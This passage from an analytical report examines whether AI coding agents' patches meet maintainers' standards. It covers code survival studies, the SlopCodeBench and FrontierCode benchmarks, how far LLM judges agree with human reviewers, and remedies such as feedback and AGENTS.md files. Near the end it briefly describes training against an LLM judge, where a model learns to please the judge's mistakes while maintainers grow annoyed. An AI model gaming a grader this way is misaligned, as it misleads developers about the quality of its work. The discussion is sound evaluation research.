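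For the four supervised agents, the choices mostly affect the size of the difference, not its direction. Copilot accounts for most of the effect, and it is the only one of the four whose code clearly outlasted human code in separate analyses of each agent.

For Devin, the result depends on how the researchers count the code. One pull request contains 41.7% of all the lines Devin added, and few of those lines had changed by the end of the year. If every line counts equally, that pull request dominates and the hazard ratio across all projects is 0.90, so Devin's code seems to last slightly longer. If every pull request counts equally, the ratio is 1.19, and Devin's code seems to change sooner. If the researchers count blocks of neighbouring lines, the ratio is 1.56.

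The result also depends on how uncertainty is estimated. Lines in one project tend to change together, because one edit can touch hundreds of them, so they aren't independent evidence. When the researchers treated them as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that Devin's code changed sooner. When they accounted for this grouping by project, only 3 did, about as many as random relabelling of the code would produce.

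Within the same projects, the study found no difference between Devin's code and human code. But only 31 projects contained both, so the study could have detected only a very large effect, such as Devin's lines changing more than three times as fast as human lines. This result therefore can't show that Devin's code lasts as well as human code.

Code can also change because people find it useful and extend it, so the reason for each change matters. Earlier studies mostly guessed the reason from keywords such as "fix" in the developer's message. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab had people label 618 changes by hand and found that labels from keyword rules matched the human labels poorly, while labels from language models matched them about as well as two people's labels match each other. After correcting for the models' mistakes, they estimated that about 24% of later changes were bug fixes, whether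 the original code came from supervised agents, Devin or humans.

Some evidence suggests that agents' code needs more repair than human code. In the hand-labelled sample, 28% of the changes to supervised agents' code were bug fixes, compared with 21% for human code, but the difference did not appear in the changes that only the models labelled. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose study Rahman, Begoug and Shihab re-examined, found that an agent's pull request was more likely than a human's to need a verified fix within 30 days (odds ratio 1.62). Rahman and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they recorded every change to a line rather than verified fixes, so their data don't rule out that agents' code needs somewhat more repair soon after merging.

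People made 87.7% of the later commits (saved sets of edits) that changed agents' code, and 96.9% of those that changed human code. When an agent changed an agent's code, it was nearly always the one that had written it. Devin usually changed its own code within days. In a sample of 20 such changes by Devin, 7 continued the original task and another 7 were the next item in a series of similar pull requests.

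Survival is also an imperfect sign of quality. A badly written function may stay untouched for years because nobody uses it or nobody dares to edit it. All of this code had already passed whatever selection, revision and review its project applied. The survival results are mildly reassuring about agents' code that people have chosen to keep, but they don't necessarily hold for everything agents produce.

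### What happens when agents extend their own code?

*SlopCodeBench* has agents make all the later changes, whereas people made most of them in those projects. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 checkpoints, an average of 5.4 per problem, and at each one the agent has to extend the program it has already written. Most coding benchmarks, including SWE-bench, score only one change, so an agent isn't penalized for a design that makes the next change difficult. Some earlier benchmarks had several steps, but they prescribed so much of the design that agents made few decisions of their own that could affect later steps.

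A program can decay while still working. In a hypothetical example, an agent writes a tool that reads sales records from one type of file. The next checkpoint adds a second file type, and the agent copies the reading code and edits the copy. When the tool later has to handle missing prices, the agent must add the same check in both places. By the fifth checkpoint, one long function contains most of the branching logic, and every new requirement means finding and changing several near-identical passages. Tests of the output would keep passing until the agent missed one of the copies.

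The benchmark measures both kinds of decay. *Verbosity* is the amount of redundant code, such as the copies in this example. *Structural erosion* is how much of the program's complexity is concentrated in a few places, such as the one long function.

None of the 15 agents tested solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs and verbosity during 75.5%. The agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as eroded as the code of 473 open-source Python projects. Those human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

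Part of the difference between the agents' code and the human projects may be due to review rather than to who wrote the code. The human projects had maintainers who could refuse a clumsy change or tidy up after one, and the agents worked without them. The results also don't establish that the decay caused the failures, since later checkpoints may have been harder.

Explicit guidance on quality reduced the initial verbosity and erosion of agents' code by up to a third, but the code then deteriorated at the same rate as without the guidance. For a single patch, this supports METR's expectation that better prompting could remove many of the faults its reviewers objected to. It gives less reason to expect that prompting alone would keep a program in good order as an agent repeatedly changes it.

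## Can an automatic grader judge code as a maintainer would?

Automatic graders can now check much of what maintainers look at, but nobody has published a test of whether their verdicts match the maintainers'. In METR's blind reviews, maintainers judged patches one at a time. With FrontierCode, a benchmark released in June 2026, Cognition tried to write down the criteria for such judgments in advance, so that programs and language models could apply them to any number of patches. In studies of similar grading tasks, language models agreed with people 78% to 96% of the time, and agreement was lowest on the question closest to a merge decision.

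### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The benchmark has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Maintainers picked the tasks, and some combine several past pull requests. The agent gets a task description about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, along with the project's guidelines on tests, formatting and style. The agents in METR's March study got no such guidelines.

Each task has its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria. According to Cognition, the criteria use these methods:

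| What the grader checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | Adds hidden tests to the project and runs them |
| Behaviour, where many solutions are valid | A language model adapts the hidden tests or the code to fit each other, then the tests run |
| Older features, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands, which must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the unfixed code, where they must fail |
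| Scope | Sets limits on which files the patch touches and how many lines it changes |
| Code quality | A language model scores the patch against a written instruction, and the score must reach a threshold |

Running the agent's tests on the unfixed code shows whether they detect the bug. In the Django example, the old code accepted usernames ending in a newline, so a test that such names are refused would fail on it. A test that the name "joe" is accepted would pass on the old code, so it can't show whether the bug was fixed. This check takes little effort and catches a common fault, since METR's staff found inadequate tests in all four test-passing patches they reviewed in August 2025.

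The check is less useful when the task is to write a new function, because any test that calls the function will fail on the old code, where the function doesn't exist. It also can't be used to require tests of behaviour that was already correct. Tim, the Django reviewer, wanted a test for a newline at the start of a name. The old pattern already rejected those names, so his test would have passed both before and after the fix.

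Adapting the tests addresses the opposite fault, in which good work fails. In the earlier pylint task, the hidden tests import a function by a name that isn't in the task description. Cognition's mutagent tool uses a language model to change such details in the tests or the agent's code, so that a correct function with a different name can pass. This is safer than letting a model write the tests, as in *SWEPatchTest*, because the maintainers' tests remain the standard. But the model could also accidentally repair a real bug or loosen a test too much, and Cognition doesn't report how often that happens.

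The scope limits would catch an agent that fixed the username pattern but also rewrote several unrelated functions. For some tasks, a language model also checks that the changes stay within one part of a file, such as a single function.

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Blockers cover problems that would stop the merge, such as wrong behaviour, poor performance or too wide a scope. Non-blockers usually cover style and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero.

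The author of each task also has to test the rubric by writing a deliberately wrong or lazy solution and trying to make it pass, then writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether it fails. Cognition has Devin look for loopholes too. The author then writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread between 0 and 100%, and a more experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result. SWE-bench Verified had no comparable search for bad patches that pass.

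### Two versions of one warning

Cognition published one example task, from the C++ project jsonschema. The agent must write a helper function called `LOG_WARNING()` that adds the prefix "warning:" to each warning and always prints it to standard error, the channel that programs use for error messages. The agent must then use the function wherever the project prints a warning.

Some of the warnings run over several lines. This simplified example has two ways to print one:

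```cpp
// Meets the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is old.\n"
              << "Please use the new one.\n";

// Fails the criterion
LOG_WARNING() << "This option is old.\n";
std::cerr << "Please use the new one.\n";
```

`std::cerr` is C++'s name for standard error. The helper currently prints there too, so users see the same text from both versions, and no test of the output could distinguish them. The project's rubric makes the first version a blocking requirement, which Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it consistently wrote the second.

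The objection is about later changes. Suppose the project later edits `LOG_WARNING()` to send warnings to a log file. The first version would send the whole warning to the file, but the second would send only the opening line and still print the rest on the screen. The task was to put all warnings behind one function so that a change like this could be made in one place, and the second version partly defeats that purpose.

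It would be surprising if every maintainer refused it, though.

The agent followed the instruction to use the helper for every message that starts with "warning:". A busy maintainer might merge the patch and tidy up the remaining lines later, or ask for the change in a one-line comment and then merge. METR's reviewers rated about a third of the agent patches they rejected as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, and this patch looks similarly close. FrontierCode allows no second round, so a patch that needs one comment scores zero, as does a patch that doesn't work.

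The example shows that the grader can assess something tests can't. It also shows how much a score depends on one maintainer's decision to call a criterion a blocker.

### Score, pass rate and the launch results

Cognition reports two numbers. The pass rate is the share of attempts that clear every blocker. The score also counts how much of the rubric each passing attempt satisfies. In a hypothetical task, the blockers are worth 70 points, style 20 and readability 10, and an agent makes five attempts:

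| Attempt | Blockers | Non-blockers | Passes? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All met | Both met | Yes | 100 |
| 2 | All met | Style missed | Yes | 80 |
| 3 | All met | Both missed | Yes | 70 |
| 4 | Scope missed | Both met | No | 0 |
| 5 | Hidden tests failed | Both met | No | 0 |

The pass rate is 60% and the score is 50%. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, because a passing attempt gets at most full marks and a failing one gets none.

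In practice, a model's score and pass rate can be close. Cognition (2026) reports a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of tasks. If both numbers come from the same runs, its passing patches earned about 93% of the available points, so the model lost far more points to the blockers than to style and readability.

At launch, Cognition ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort and reported the best level. It gave scores for three nested sets of tasks:

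| Model | 50 hardest (Diamond) | 100 hardest (Main) | All 150 (Extended) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

On the 50 hardest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

Because the sets overlap, their averages understate how uneven the results are. If every task counts equally and the same effort level was best throughout, Claude Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, while Kimi K2.6 scored about 28% and 79%. The two models are therefore fairly close on the easiest third, and most of the gap between them comes from the other tasks.

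The lowest score, 13.4%, drew the most attention. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, wrote that it means maintainers would reject 86.6% of the model's pull requests. Hyrax treats a score as a pass rate, which probably makes little difference here, and applies a result from the 50 hardest tasks to the model's work in general. On all 150 tasks, at most 48% of the model's attempts failed a blocker. Hyrax also assumes that maintainers would refuse a pull request exactly when it fails a blocker, which is what needs testing.

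In the newsletter *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) called the benchmark "reassuringly hard". Difficulty alone isn't evidence of validity, since a rubric can be hard to satisfy either because it captures good judgment or because it makes arbitrary demands. Scores have risen since the launch, and Cognition has replaced the benchmark with a stricter version.

### How often do language models agree with human reviewers?

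An LLM judge is a language model that grades work against instructions. FrontierCode uses one to grade code quality and to do some of its scope checks. How closely LLM judges agree with people depends heavily on how open-ended the question is.

An automatic judge agrees closely with people when it only has to match a claim against known facts. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge decided whether reported security weaknesses matched the documented evidence. Two security researchers, who did not see its decisions, checked a random sample of 50 findings. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48. In the other two, the judge had wrongly rejected a match.

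Agreement is somewhat lower on whether code breaks a written requirement. *ProjDevBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects, reports that its automatic judge reached the same verdict as the majority of human reviewers 85.2% of the time. Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.71, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 49% of the verdicts.

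*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) is the closest study to a maintainer's decision. Human raters and an LLM judge with a rubric decided whether 115 patches were valid, and the judge matched the human consensus on about 78% of them. Nine of the 25 disagreements were over changes that went beyond the reported problem. Reviewers often have to decide whether to accept such changes, but FrontierCode mostly takes that decision away from the judge by setting fixed limits on files and lines.

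The human raters were unanimous on only 81 of the 115 patches, and the judge's errors were often on patches that had divided them. Part of the 22% disagreement therefore comes from uncertainty about the right answer, since maintainers themselves would disagree about some patches.

Some studies report very high agreement on quality ratings, but the choice of statistic matters. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared an automatic judge's ratings of code review comments with people's ratings. For ratings of clarity, the ordinary kappa was 0.64, while a weighted kappa, which hardly penalises ratings one step apart, was 0.97. The weighted figure is reasonable for ranking comments but less relevant to a criterion with a threshold, because one step can turn a pass into a fail.

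A high correlation with human scores also doesn't show that a judge would pass the same patches as a person. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes a study in which a judge's scores for translated code had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores, against 0.34 for the best traditional measure. But a judge that always gave one point less than a person would have a perfect correlation and still fail patches that the person would pass.

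LLM judges have done worse at deciding whether code is correct without running it. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) tested eight models on 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo, often misjudged correctness, and the smaller models could not do the task. GPT-4-turbo dates from 2023, so current models may do much better. FrontierCode avoids most of the problem by checking correctness with tests and using the judge for softer qualities.

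LLM judges also have biases that a single agreement figure doesn't show. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that verdicts on code change with the model, task format and prompt wording, and that smaller or open models often accept incorrect code as correct. Cognition's launch post does not name its judge model, so outsiders can't check whether it favors code from some models over others.

A patch that fails one blocker scores zero, so wrongly failing a patch on a blocker matters more than doing so on a non-blocker, which would lower the score by only a few points. Suppose a language model judges five blockers and has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good patch on each. If the errors are independent, only about 77% of good patches would pass all five. With seven such blockers, about 70% would pass. Cognition does not say how many blockers depend on a language model, so the share of good patches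 wrongly rejected could be much smaller.

### Does FrontierCode measure what maintainers would merge?

Cognition says that maintainers would approve any pull request that meets its criteria. Its scores also rely on the assumption that maintainers would refuse any pull request that fails a blocker. The maintainers who wrote the criteria presumably believe both, but they may have asked for more while spending 40 hours on a standard than they do in everyday review.

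There is some evidence that a grader's rubric can be stricter than the maintainers who merged the code. In 60% of the original tasks and 80% of those in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the reference solution differs from the change that the project merged. Part of the difference may come from tasks that combine several pull requests. But Cognition says that its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code, and once a security hole, which it reported to the maintainers. A rubric that catches such faults is better at recognising good code than the original review was, but it is also stricter than the decision it is supposed to predict.

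METR handled this problem by showing its reviewers golden patches, and they accepted 68%. Cognition gives no equivalent figure for the merged human changes behind its tasks. If only 68% of those changes would clear the blockers, a model's 52% pass rate would be much closer to the human rate than it looks.

The new version moves further in this direction. It has 43% more blockers, some of which test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, if the description mentions a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should find and fix both. Many maintainers would welcome that, but others prefer a pull request that does one thing, and would merge the reported fix and open a new issue for the other bug.

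Cognition's main evidence that the grader is accurate is an 81% figure, which it describes in two ways. In one place, FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of *false positives* than SWE-bench Pro. In another, it makes 81% fewer *misclassification errors* than other leading benchmarks, which would include false negatives. The difference matters because a grader can reduce false positives by rejecting more patches, without becoming more accurate overall.

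In a hypothetical example, SWE-bench Pro wrongly passes 20 of 100 patches and wrongly fails 10. If the 81% reduction refers to false positives, FrontierCode would wrongly pass about 4, and the number of good patches it wrongly fails would be unknown. If it refers to all errors, FrontierCode would make about 6 errors in total.

Either way, the baseline is weak. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* counts a task as solved if its tests pass, without checking quality, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its public tasks are broken. Cognition also defines a false positive as an incorrect solution that passes. A low false-positive rate would therefore show that the grader recognises incorrect code, but not whether it agrees with maintainers about code that works.

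Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because Cognition keeps the tasks private. That protects them from contamination, which has damaged SWE-bench Verified, but it also prevents the kind of independent audit that exposed faults in SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode results from Cognition and labels the benchmark "Not enough info". It notes that different models ran in different harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin, so a difference between two scores may partly reflect the software around the models. In version 1.1, a run also scores zero if Cognition flags it for unfair use of the internet, regardless of the code's quality.

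Cognition also has commercial interests in the results. It sells Devin, trains its own models, and runs other companies' models inside its product. Silas Alberti, who helped write the launch post, also appears in Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), which promotes Claude Fable 5 as the first Claude model he would trust to run overnight. These interests don't all favor the same results, and one published result is unfavorable to Cognition. Among the eight models it compared on both versions, its own SWE-2 fell from third on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

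A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Maintainers who did not help write the rubrics would review agents' patches for FrontierCode tasks, mixed with the merged human changes, without being told which were which. Two maintainers would judge each patch, to measure how often they agree. Comparing their decisions with the grader's on each patch would give the false positive and false negative rates, which the 81% figure leaves unclear.

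A version of this experiment using METR's patches would take less work, because maintainers have already judged 265 test-passing agent patches and 47 human ones. Someone could write rubrics for those issues without seeing the verdicts, grade the patches automatically, and compare each result with the maintainers' decision.

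## Is the gap closing, and does feedback close it?

Nobody has shown that the gap is closing. In METR's study of five models, test scores rose faster than the rate at which maintainers accepted the models' patches between June 2024 and September 2025, but five models are too few to establish a trend. Feedback probably closes part of the gap, since many of the refused patches needed only small repairs. The size of the effect is uncertain because studies of feedback so far either observe live projects without controlling who gets feedback or grade the results with tests.

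### The trend in METR's data

METR fitted a straight line to the five models' test scores by release date, and another to their merge rates, adjusted by the golden baseline (maintainers accepted 68% of human fixes that had already been merged). The merge line rises 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test line, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5% level, and METR calls it weak evidence.

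Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year. By the same algebra that gave the average rates, the two differences imply that the test score rose by about 28 points a year, the raw merge rate by about 12.5 and the adjusted merge rate by about 18.

Higher pass rates alone can explain why the gap widened. If maintainers had accepted the average share, 39%, of every model's test-passing patches, the raw merge rate would have risen by about 11 points a year. The actual rate rose slightly faster than that.

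The estimate changes a lot depending on which data are included. In this table, a positive number means the test score rose faster than maintainers' acceptance.

| Data | Difference (points a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, not adjusted | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Patches rated over 80% of the way to mergeable count as accepted, not adjusted | 12.3 | 4.0 |
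| Only models that were state of the art at release, adjusted | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn only, adjusted | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx only, adjusted | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| pytest only, adjusted | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The state-of-the-art row leaves out GPT-5, whose code quality the maintainers criticised more than that of Anthropic's models. GPT-5 is one of the two newest models, so it pulls down the recent end of the merge line, and more than half of the difference disappears without it. The standard error also more than doubles, which is surprising because dropping GPT-5 raises the standard error of the *average* gap only from 2.7 to 3.0 points. METR doesn't explain why the trend's standard error rises so much more.

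In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the test score, but the standard error is large enough that the true difference could be zero. The scikit-learn and Sphinx estimates are 33.5 points apart, which is more than sampling error would easily explain. Models may have improved differently on different projects, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so either result could also reflect one person's preferences.

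### Why five models can't settle it

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and the other four models between February and September 2025, so the trend depends mostly on how one old model compares with four newer ones. If maintainers had rejected four more of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30 test-passing patches, its adjusted gap would have been about 6 points larger and the trend would have fallen from 9.6 to about 5 points a year.

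METR's standard errors leave out the effect of choosing different models, which could be larger than the effect of choosing different patches. The five models differ in developer, size and training as well as age. GPT-5 is the only one from OpenAI, so the data can't separate the effect of a model being newer from the effect of it being made by OpenAI.

The trend also depends on the golden baseline, whose 95% interval runs from 54% to 80%. Dividing the raw merge slope by 54% instead of 68% gives a difference of about 5 points a year, and dividing it by 80% gives about 12.

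### Did merge rates improve at all?

In March 2026, the Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data. It looked only at the merge rates, not the test scores, and suggested that they rose in one step towards the end of 2024 and then stayed flat.

The author checked this impression with leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one model, fits a curve to the other four, predicts the removed model's merge rate, and repeats this for each model. The average squared error of the predictions, which the post calls a Brier score, measures how well each curve predicts data it was not fitted to. The last column is the square root of that score.

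| Curve | Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line sloping upwards | 0.0129 | 11.4 points |
| One step, then flat | 0.0117 | 10.8 points |
| The same rate throughout | 0.0100 | 10.0 points |

The post concludes that language models "have not improved in their programming abilities for over a year".

The data can't support that. The typical errors differ by less than two points across only five predictions. The method also puts the sloping line at a disadvantage, because predicting the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet means extending a line back eight months from four models released within seven months of each other. Small changes in the rates of those four would change the line's prediction a lot, whereas a constant can't be far off. The constant also beat the step that the author had seen in the plot. If the constant were right, merge rates would not have improved even between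 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its successors, which suggests that the comparison is too weak to choose between the curves.

METR's line rises by about 7 points in the raw merge rate between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A real improvement of that size would have been hard to see, because with 95 issues per model, the sampling error on the difference between two models is about 6 points. The flat stretch also covers only seven months, and merge rates aren't the same as programming ability. Over those months, the agents went from passing the tests on 54% of issues to 66%.

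Readers who replied to the post mostly criticised the choice of models. Some argued that a sequence of Sonnet, Sonnet, Opus, GPT-5 and Sonnet mixes flagship models with cheaper ones, and that a single OpenAI model is better evidence about OpenAI than about progress. Others pointed out that many people had noticed a jump in quality with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which METR did not test, or that being merged without feedback is a demanding standard for human work too.

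Entropic Thoughts anticipated the point about newer models in a postscript. The author accepts that there may have been another jump, but notes that people also claimed rapid improvement throughout 2025, and that nobody had measured merge rates for later models as carefully. This is a fair criticism of claims based on impressions, but it applies equally to the claim that nothing has improved.

### FrontierCode scores in 2026

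FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark with grading rules written by maintainers, is the best available source on newer models. It has had three versions since June 2026, and the top scores across them do not show a trend. Claude Opus 4.8 had the top score on the 100 hardest tasks of version 1.0, with 34.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score on both later versions, with 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0, so the fall between those two doesn't mean that models got worse.

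Version 2.0 is harder in several ways. Cognition drew its tasks from 55% more projects, and the reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1. Epoch AI lists the two versions separately. The eight models that Cognition scored on both show how much the version matters:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
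| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 |

The eight models score within 11 points of each other on version 1.1, but 28 points separate the best from the worst on version 2.0, because the two leaders lost much less than the rest. The leaders may be better at working out unstated requirements, which version 2.0 tests more heavily, or they may just cope better with larger changes. We can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

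Measuring a trend requires scores for successive models on the same version of the benchmark, and few exist. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% on version 1.1 in July 2026. It traces the 54.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 to Cognition's own data file, which it retrieved in October. The gain would be about one point, too small to distinguish from noise, and the older figure comes from a different document. The listing also shows that Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at medium reasoning effort, which suggests that longer reasoning did not make its patches more acceptable.

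Even a clear rise in the score within one version would not show whether the gap is closing. The score combines hidden tests with the maintainers' other requirements, so it would rise if models only got better at passing the tests. Measuring the gap would take data, for each generation of models, on how often a patch passes the hidden tests but fails another blocker.

### Telling the agent what the project expects

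The simplest remedy is to give the agent the project's standards before it starts. Many projects now keep a file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each task. It covers how to build the software and run its tests, and which conventions to follow. If maintainers refuse patches because the agent didn't know their conventions, the file should help.

The measured effect of context files on test results has been disappointing so far. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) tested agents on SWE-bench tasks with context files written by a language model, and on a new set of issues from projects whose developers had written their own. Neither kind of file generally raised the rate of solved tasks, and both increased the cost of running the agents by more than 20% on average. The agents followed the instructions in the files, but overviews of the project's structure, which model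 developers recommend, did not help.

The files could still make patches more acceptable. Suppose an agent normally writes a correct function with the wrong formatting, and the file makes it run the formatter. A maintainer would notice the difference, but the hidden tests would pass either way, so a study that counts passes would record no effect. Agents were found to follow such instructions, which is a reason to expect some benefit, and Gloaguen concludes that the files are useful for specifying unusual coding practices.

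Another experiment has the same limitation. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varies how the agent receives the project's context, starting with 12 tasks from merged pull requests in Python projects with good AGENTS.md files. It grades each patch with the tests from the human pull request. It excludes the SWE-bench projects because none of them maintains an AGENTS.md file, so METR's agents would have found none in the projects they worked on.

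FrontierCode comes closer to a useful test, because its prompts include guidelines on testing, formatting and style, and its grader checks more than behaviour. Models still fail many of the tasks. But there is no matching run without the guidelines, so the scores don't show how much the guidelines help.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed the task about warning messages by sending only the first line of a long warning through the new helper function. The guidelines that Cognition published with the task have no rule against this. They explain how to format the code and where to put tests, and the style section only tells the agent which version of the code to start from. A maintainer could add a rule about long warnings, but would probably think of it only after seeing a patch that made this mistake.

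### Giving the agent another attempt

Review comments give the agent the missing rule in time for it to revise its patch. Human contributors already revise their patches after review, and the human patches in METR's baseline are the final versions. METR therefore compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work, which is one reason it doesn't claim that the gap is a limit on what agents can do.

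Studies of live projects suggest that review helps. In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026), receiving at least one review was the strongest correlate of whether a project merged an agent's pull request. In 32 of the pull requests that the study sorted by how the collaboration went, reviewers made requests that the agent could act on, and projects apparently merged 30 of the 32.

Selection surely explains part of this. Maintainers are more likely to review a pull request they already want, and they close many of the others without comment. The study's term "actionable review loop" also describes exchanges that were going well. Larger changes were less likely to be merged. More revisions or added tests raised the chance of a merge only when they also reduced the reviewer's uncertainty.

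Longer review discussions are associated with worse results for agents. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that each additional reviewer comment increased the odds of a merge by 2.7% for people's pull requests but decreased them by 2.8% for agents'. After ten comments, a pull request's chance of being merged would go from 50% to about 57% if a person wrote it, and to about 43% if an agent did.

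These figures can't establish that people learn from comments and agents don't, because nobody assigned the comments at random. The study suggests that many comments on an agent's pull request may instead be a sign that it needs a lot of correction. A person's pull request might attract many comments because the feature is important and colleagues want to get it right.

Automatic feedback can also make agents' work worse. In *SpecBench*, giving agents more visible tests improved results on a database but worsened them on a compiler. Whether another attempt helps depends on whether the feedback covers what the agent got wrong.

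In a controlled experiment, the agent would retry every refused patch but see the maintainers' comments for only a randomly chosen half. The other half would serve as a comparison, because some patches would improve just from trying again. Maintainers who had not seen the first attempts would then judge the new patches, mixed with human ones. METR already has much of the material, because its reviewers wrote feedback on the patches in their own words.

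### Putting an AI reviewer before the human one

Human comments take people a lot of time, so a language model could read each patch first. It would compare the patch with the project's standards and either send it back with objections or pass it on to a maintainer. Agents already review other agents' pull requests in many projects, but that doesn't show that the practice works.

Evidence on LLM judges gives a rough idea of what such a filter might achieve. In the closest study, a judge with a written rubric agreed with the consensus of human raters on about 78% of patches. If a judge were right 78% of the time on both good and bad patches, and received 100 test-passing patches of which 39 were mergeable, as in METR's raw results, it would let through about 30 good patches and 13 bad ones. Maintainers would then accept about 70% of the patches they saw, up from 39%.

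Much of that improvement would come from removing bad patches, since the agent would produce no more good patches than before and the filter would discard nine of them. The number of mergeable patches rises only if the agent can use the objections to repair its work. Even then, the agent may try to fix faults that the judge flags but no maintainer cares about. The filter still saves maintainers time, which matters to projects with hundreds of unread pull requests.

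### Training on quality

The remaining remedy is to change what the model's reinforcement learning rewards. If the score comes only from tests, a tidy patch and a messy patch that both pass earn the same reward. A rubric or an LLM judge could give the tidy patch 100 points and the messy one 70, so training would favour the tidy patch.

Training would then reinforce the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rated long comments as good documentation, the model would learn to write long comments. The judge's ratings would keep rising while maintainers grew more annoyed, and developers who measured progress with the same judge would not notice the problem.

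Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show what this remedy has achieved, but maintainers' reasons for refusing patches are indirect evidence. METR attributes the change in results from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly to better code quality, while the number of test-passing patches hardly rose. Training can therefore improve quality without much change in test scores, though METR's data don't show which part of Anthropic's training was responsible.

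SWE-2's drop on FrontierCode isn't good evidence that training on rubrics fits a model too closely to them. Cognition wrote the FrontierCode rubrics and also trained SWE-2, which lost 26 points when the benchmark moved to version 2.0. But Kimi K3 lost slightly more, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash lost nearly as much.

### Missing information or missing ability?

If an agent uses the wrong date format because nobody told it which one the project prefers, one comment fixes the problem. An agent that still writes a faulty algorithm after a reviewer explains the fault has reached a limit of its ability, at least for now. METR's reviewers saw only first attempts, so their rejections include both kinds of failure.

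The maintainers' ratings allow a rough estimate of how much one round of small corrections could help. Out of 100 issues, maintainers would have merged about 23 patches, and they rated another 11 as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. If one round of comments made all 11 mergeable and no others, the raw figure would be 34. About 85% of the human patches are mergeable or more than 80% of the way there, and dividing 34 by 85% instead of 68% gives about 40, compared with 58 that passed the tests. The adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 18. The true effect could be smaller, because the agent might get some of the small repairs wrong, or larger, because comments might also fix some of the worse patches.

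The evidence suggests that feedback and instructions remove many faults of style, testing and formatting, but that a substantial share of faults remains. Agents follow written instructions. In *SlopCodeBench*, guidance on quality gave cleaner first versions but did not slow the later decline in quality. METR's maintainers also refused some patches because the code did not work. The thoroughness that Cognition tests in version 2.0 also depends largely on ability.

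The boundary between the two depends partly on what people expect of an agent. Cognition wants an agent to work out the preferences behind an informal request and finish without repeated corrections. By that standard, an agent that needs a comment to learn that it should reuse an existing function has fallen short, because an experienced contributor would have looked for one. By METR's standard, the same agent may be capable, since human developers get comments too. A maintainer with 500 open pull requests would care more about who has to write the comment than about this distinction.

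## Does the same gap appear outside software?

The gap probably appears outside software too, but the evidence is much thinner than for code, and automatic graders are sometimes too strict instead of too generous. In one 2026 experiment, agents did all the engineering for two machine-learning papers, and the researchers whose questions the agents were answering rejected both. In finance, an LLM judge gave agents' spreadsheets higher marks than experts did. But LLM judges have also given students' data projects much lower marks than teaching assistants did. METR measured how much of the code that passes an automatic grader professionals would accept, but nobody seems to have done the same for documents or research.

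### Grading work that has no tests

Unit tests work by running code, so they can't grade work such as a legal memo. Automatic grading of that kind of work relies on a checklist of criteria, a reference answer or an LLM judge's overall opinion. A language model usually applies the checklist or reference answer too.

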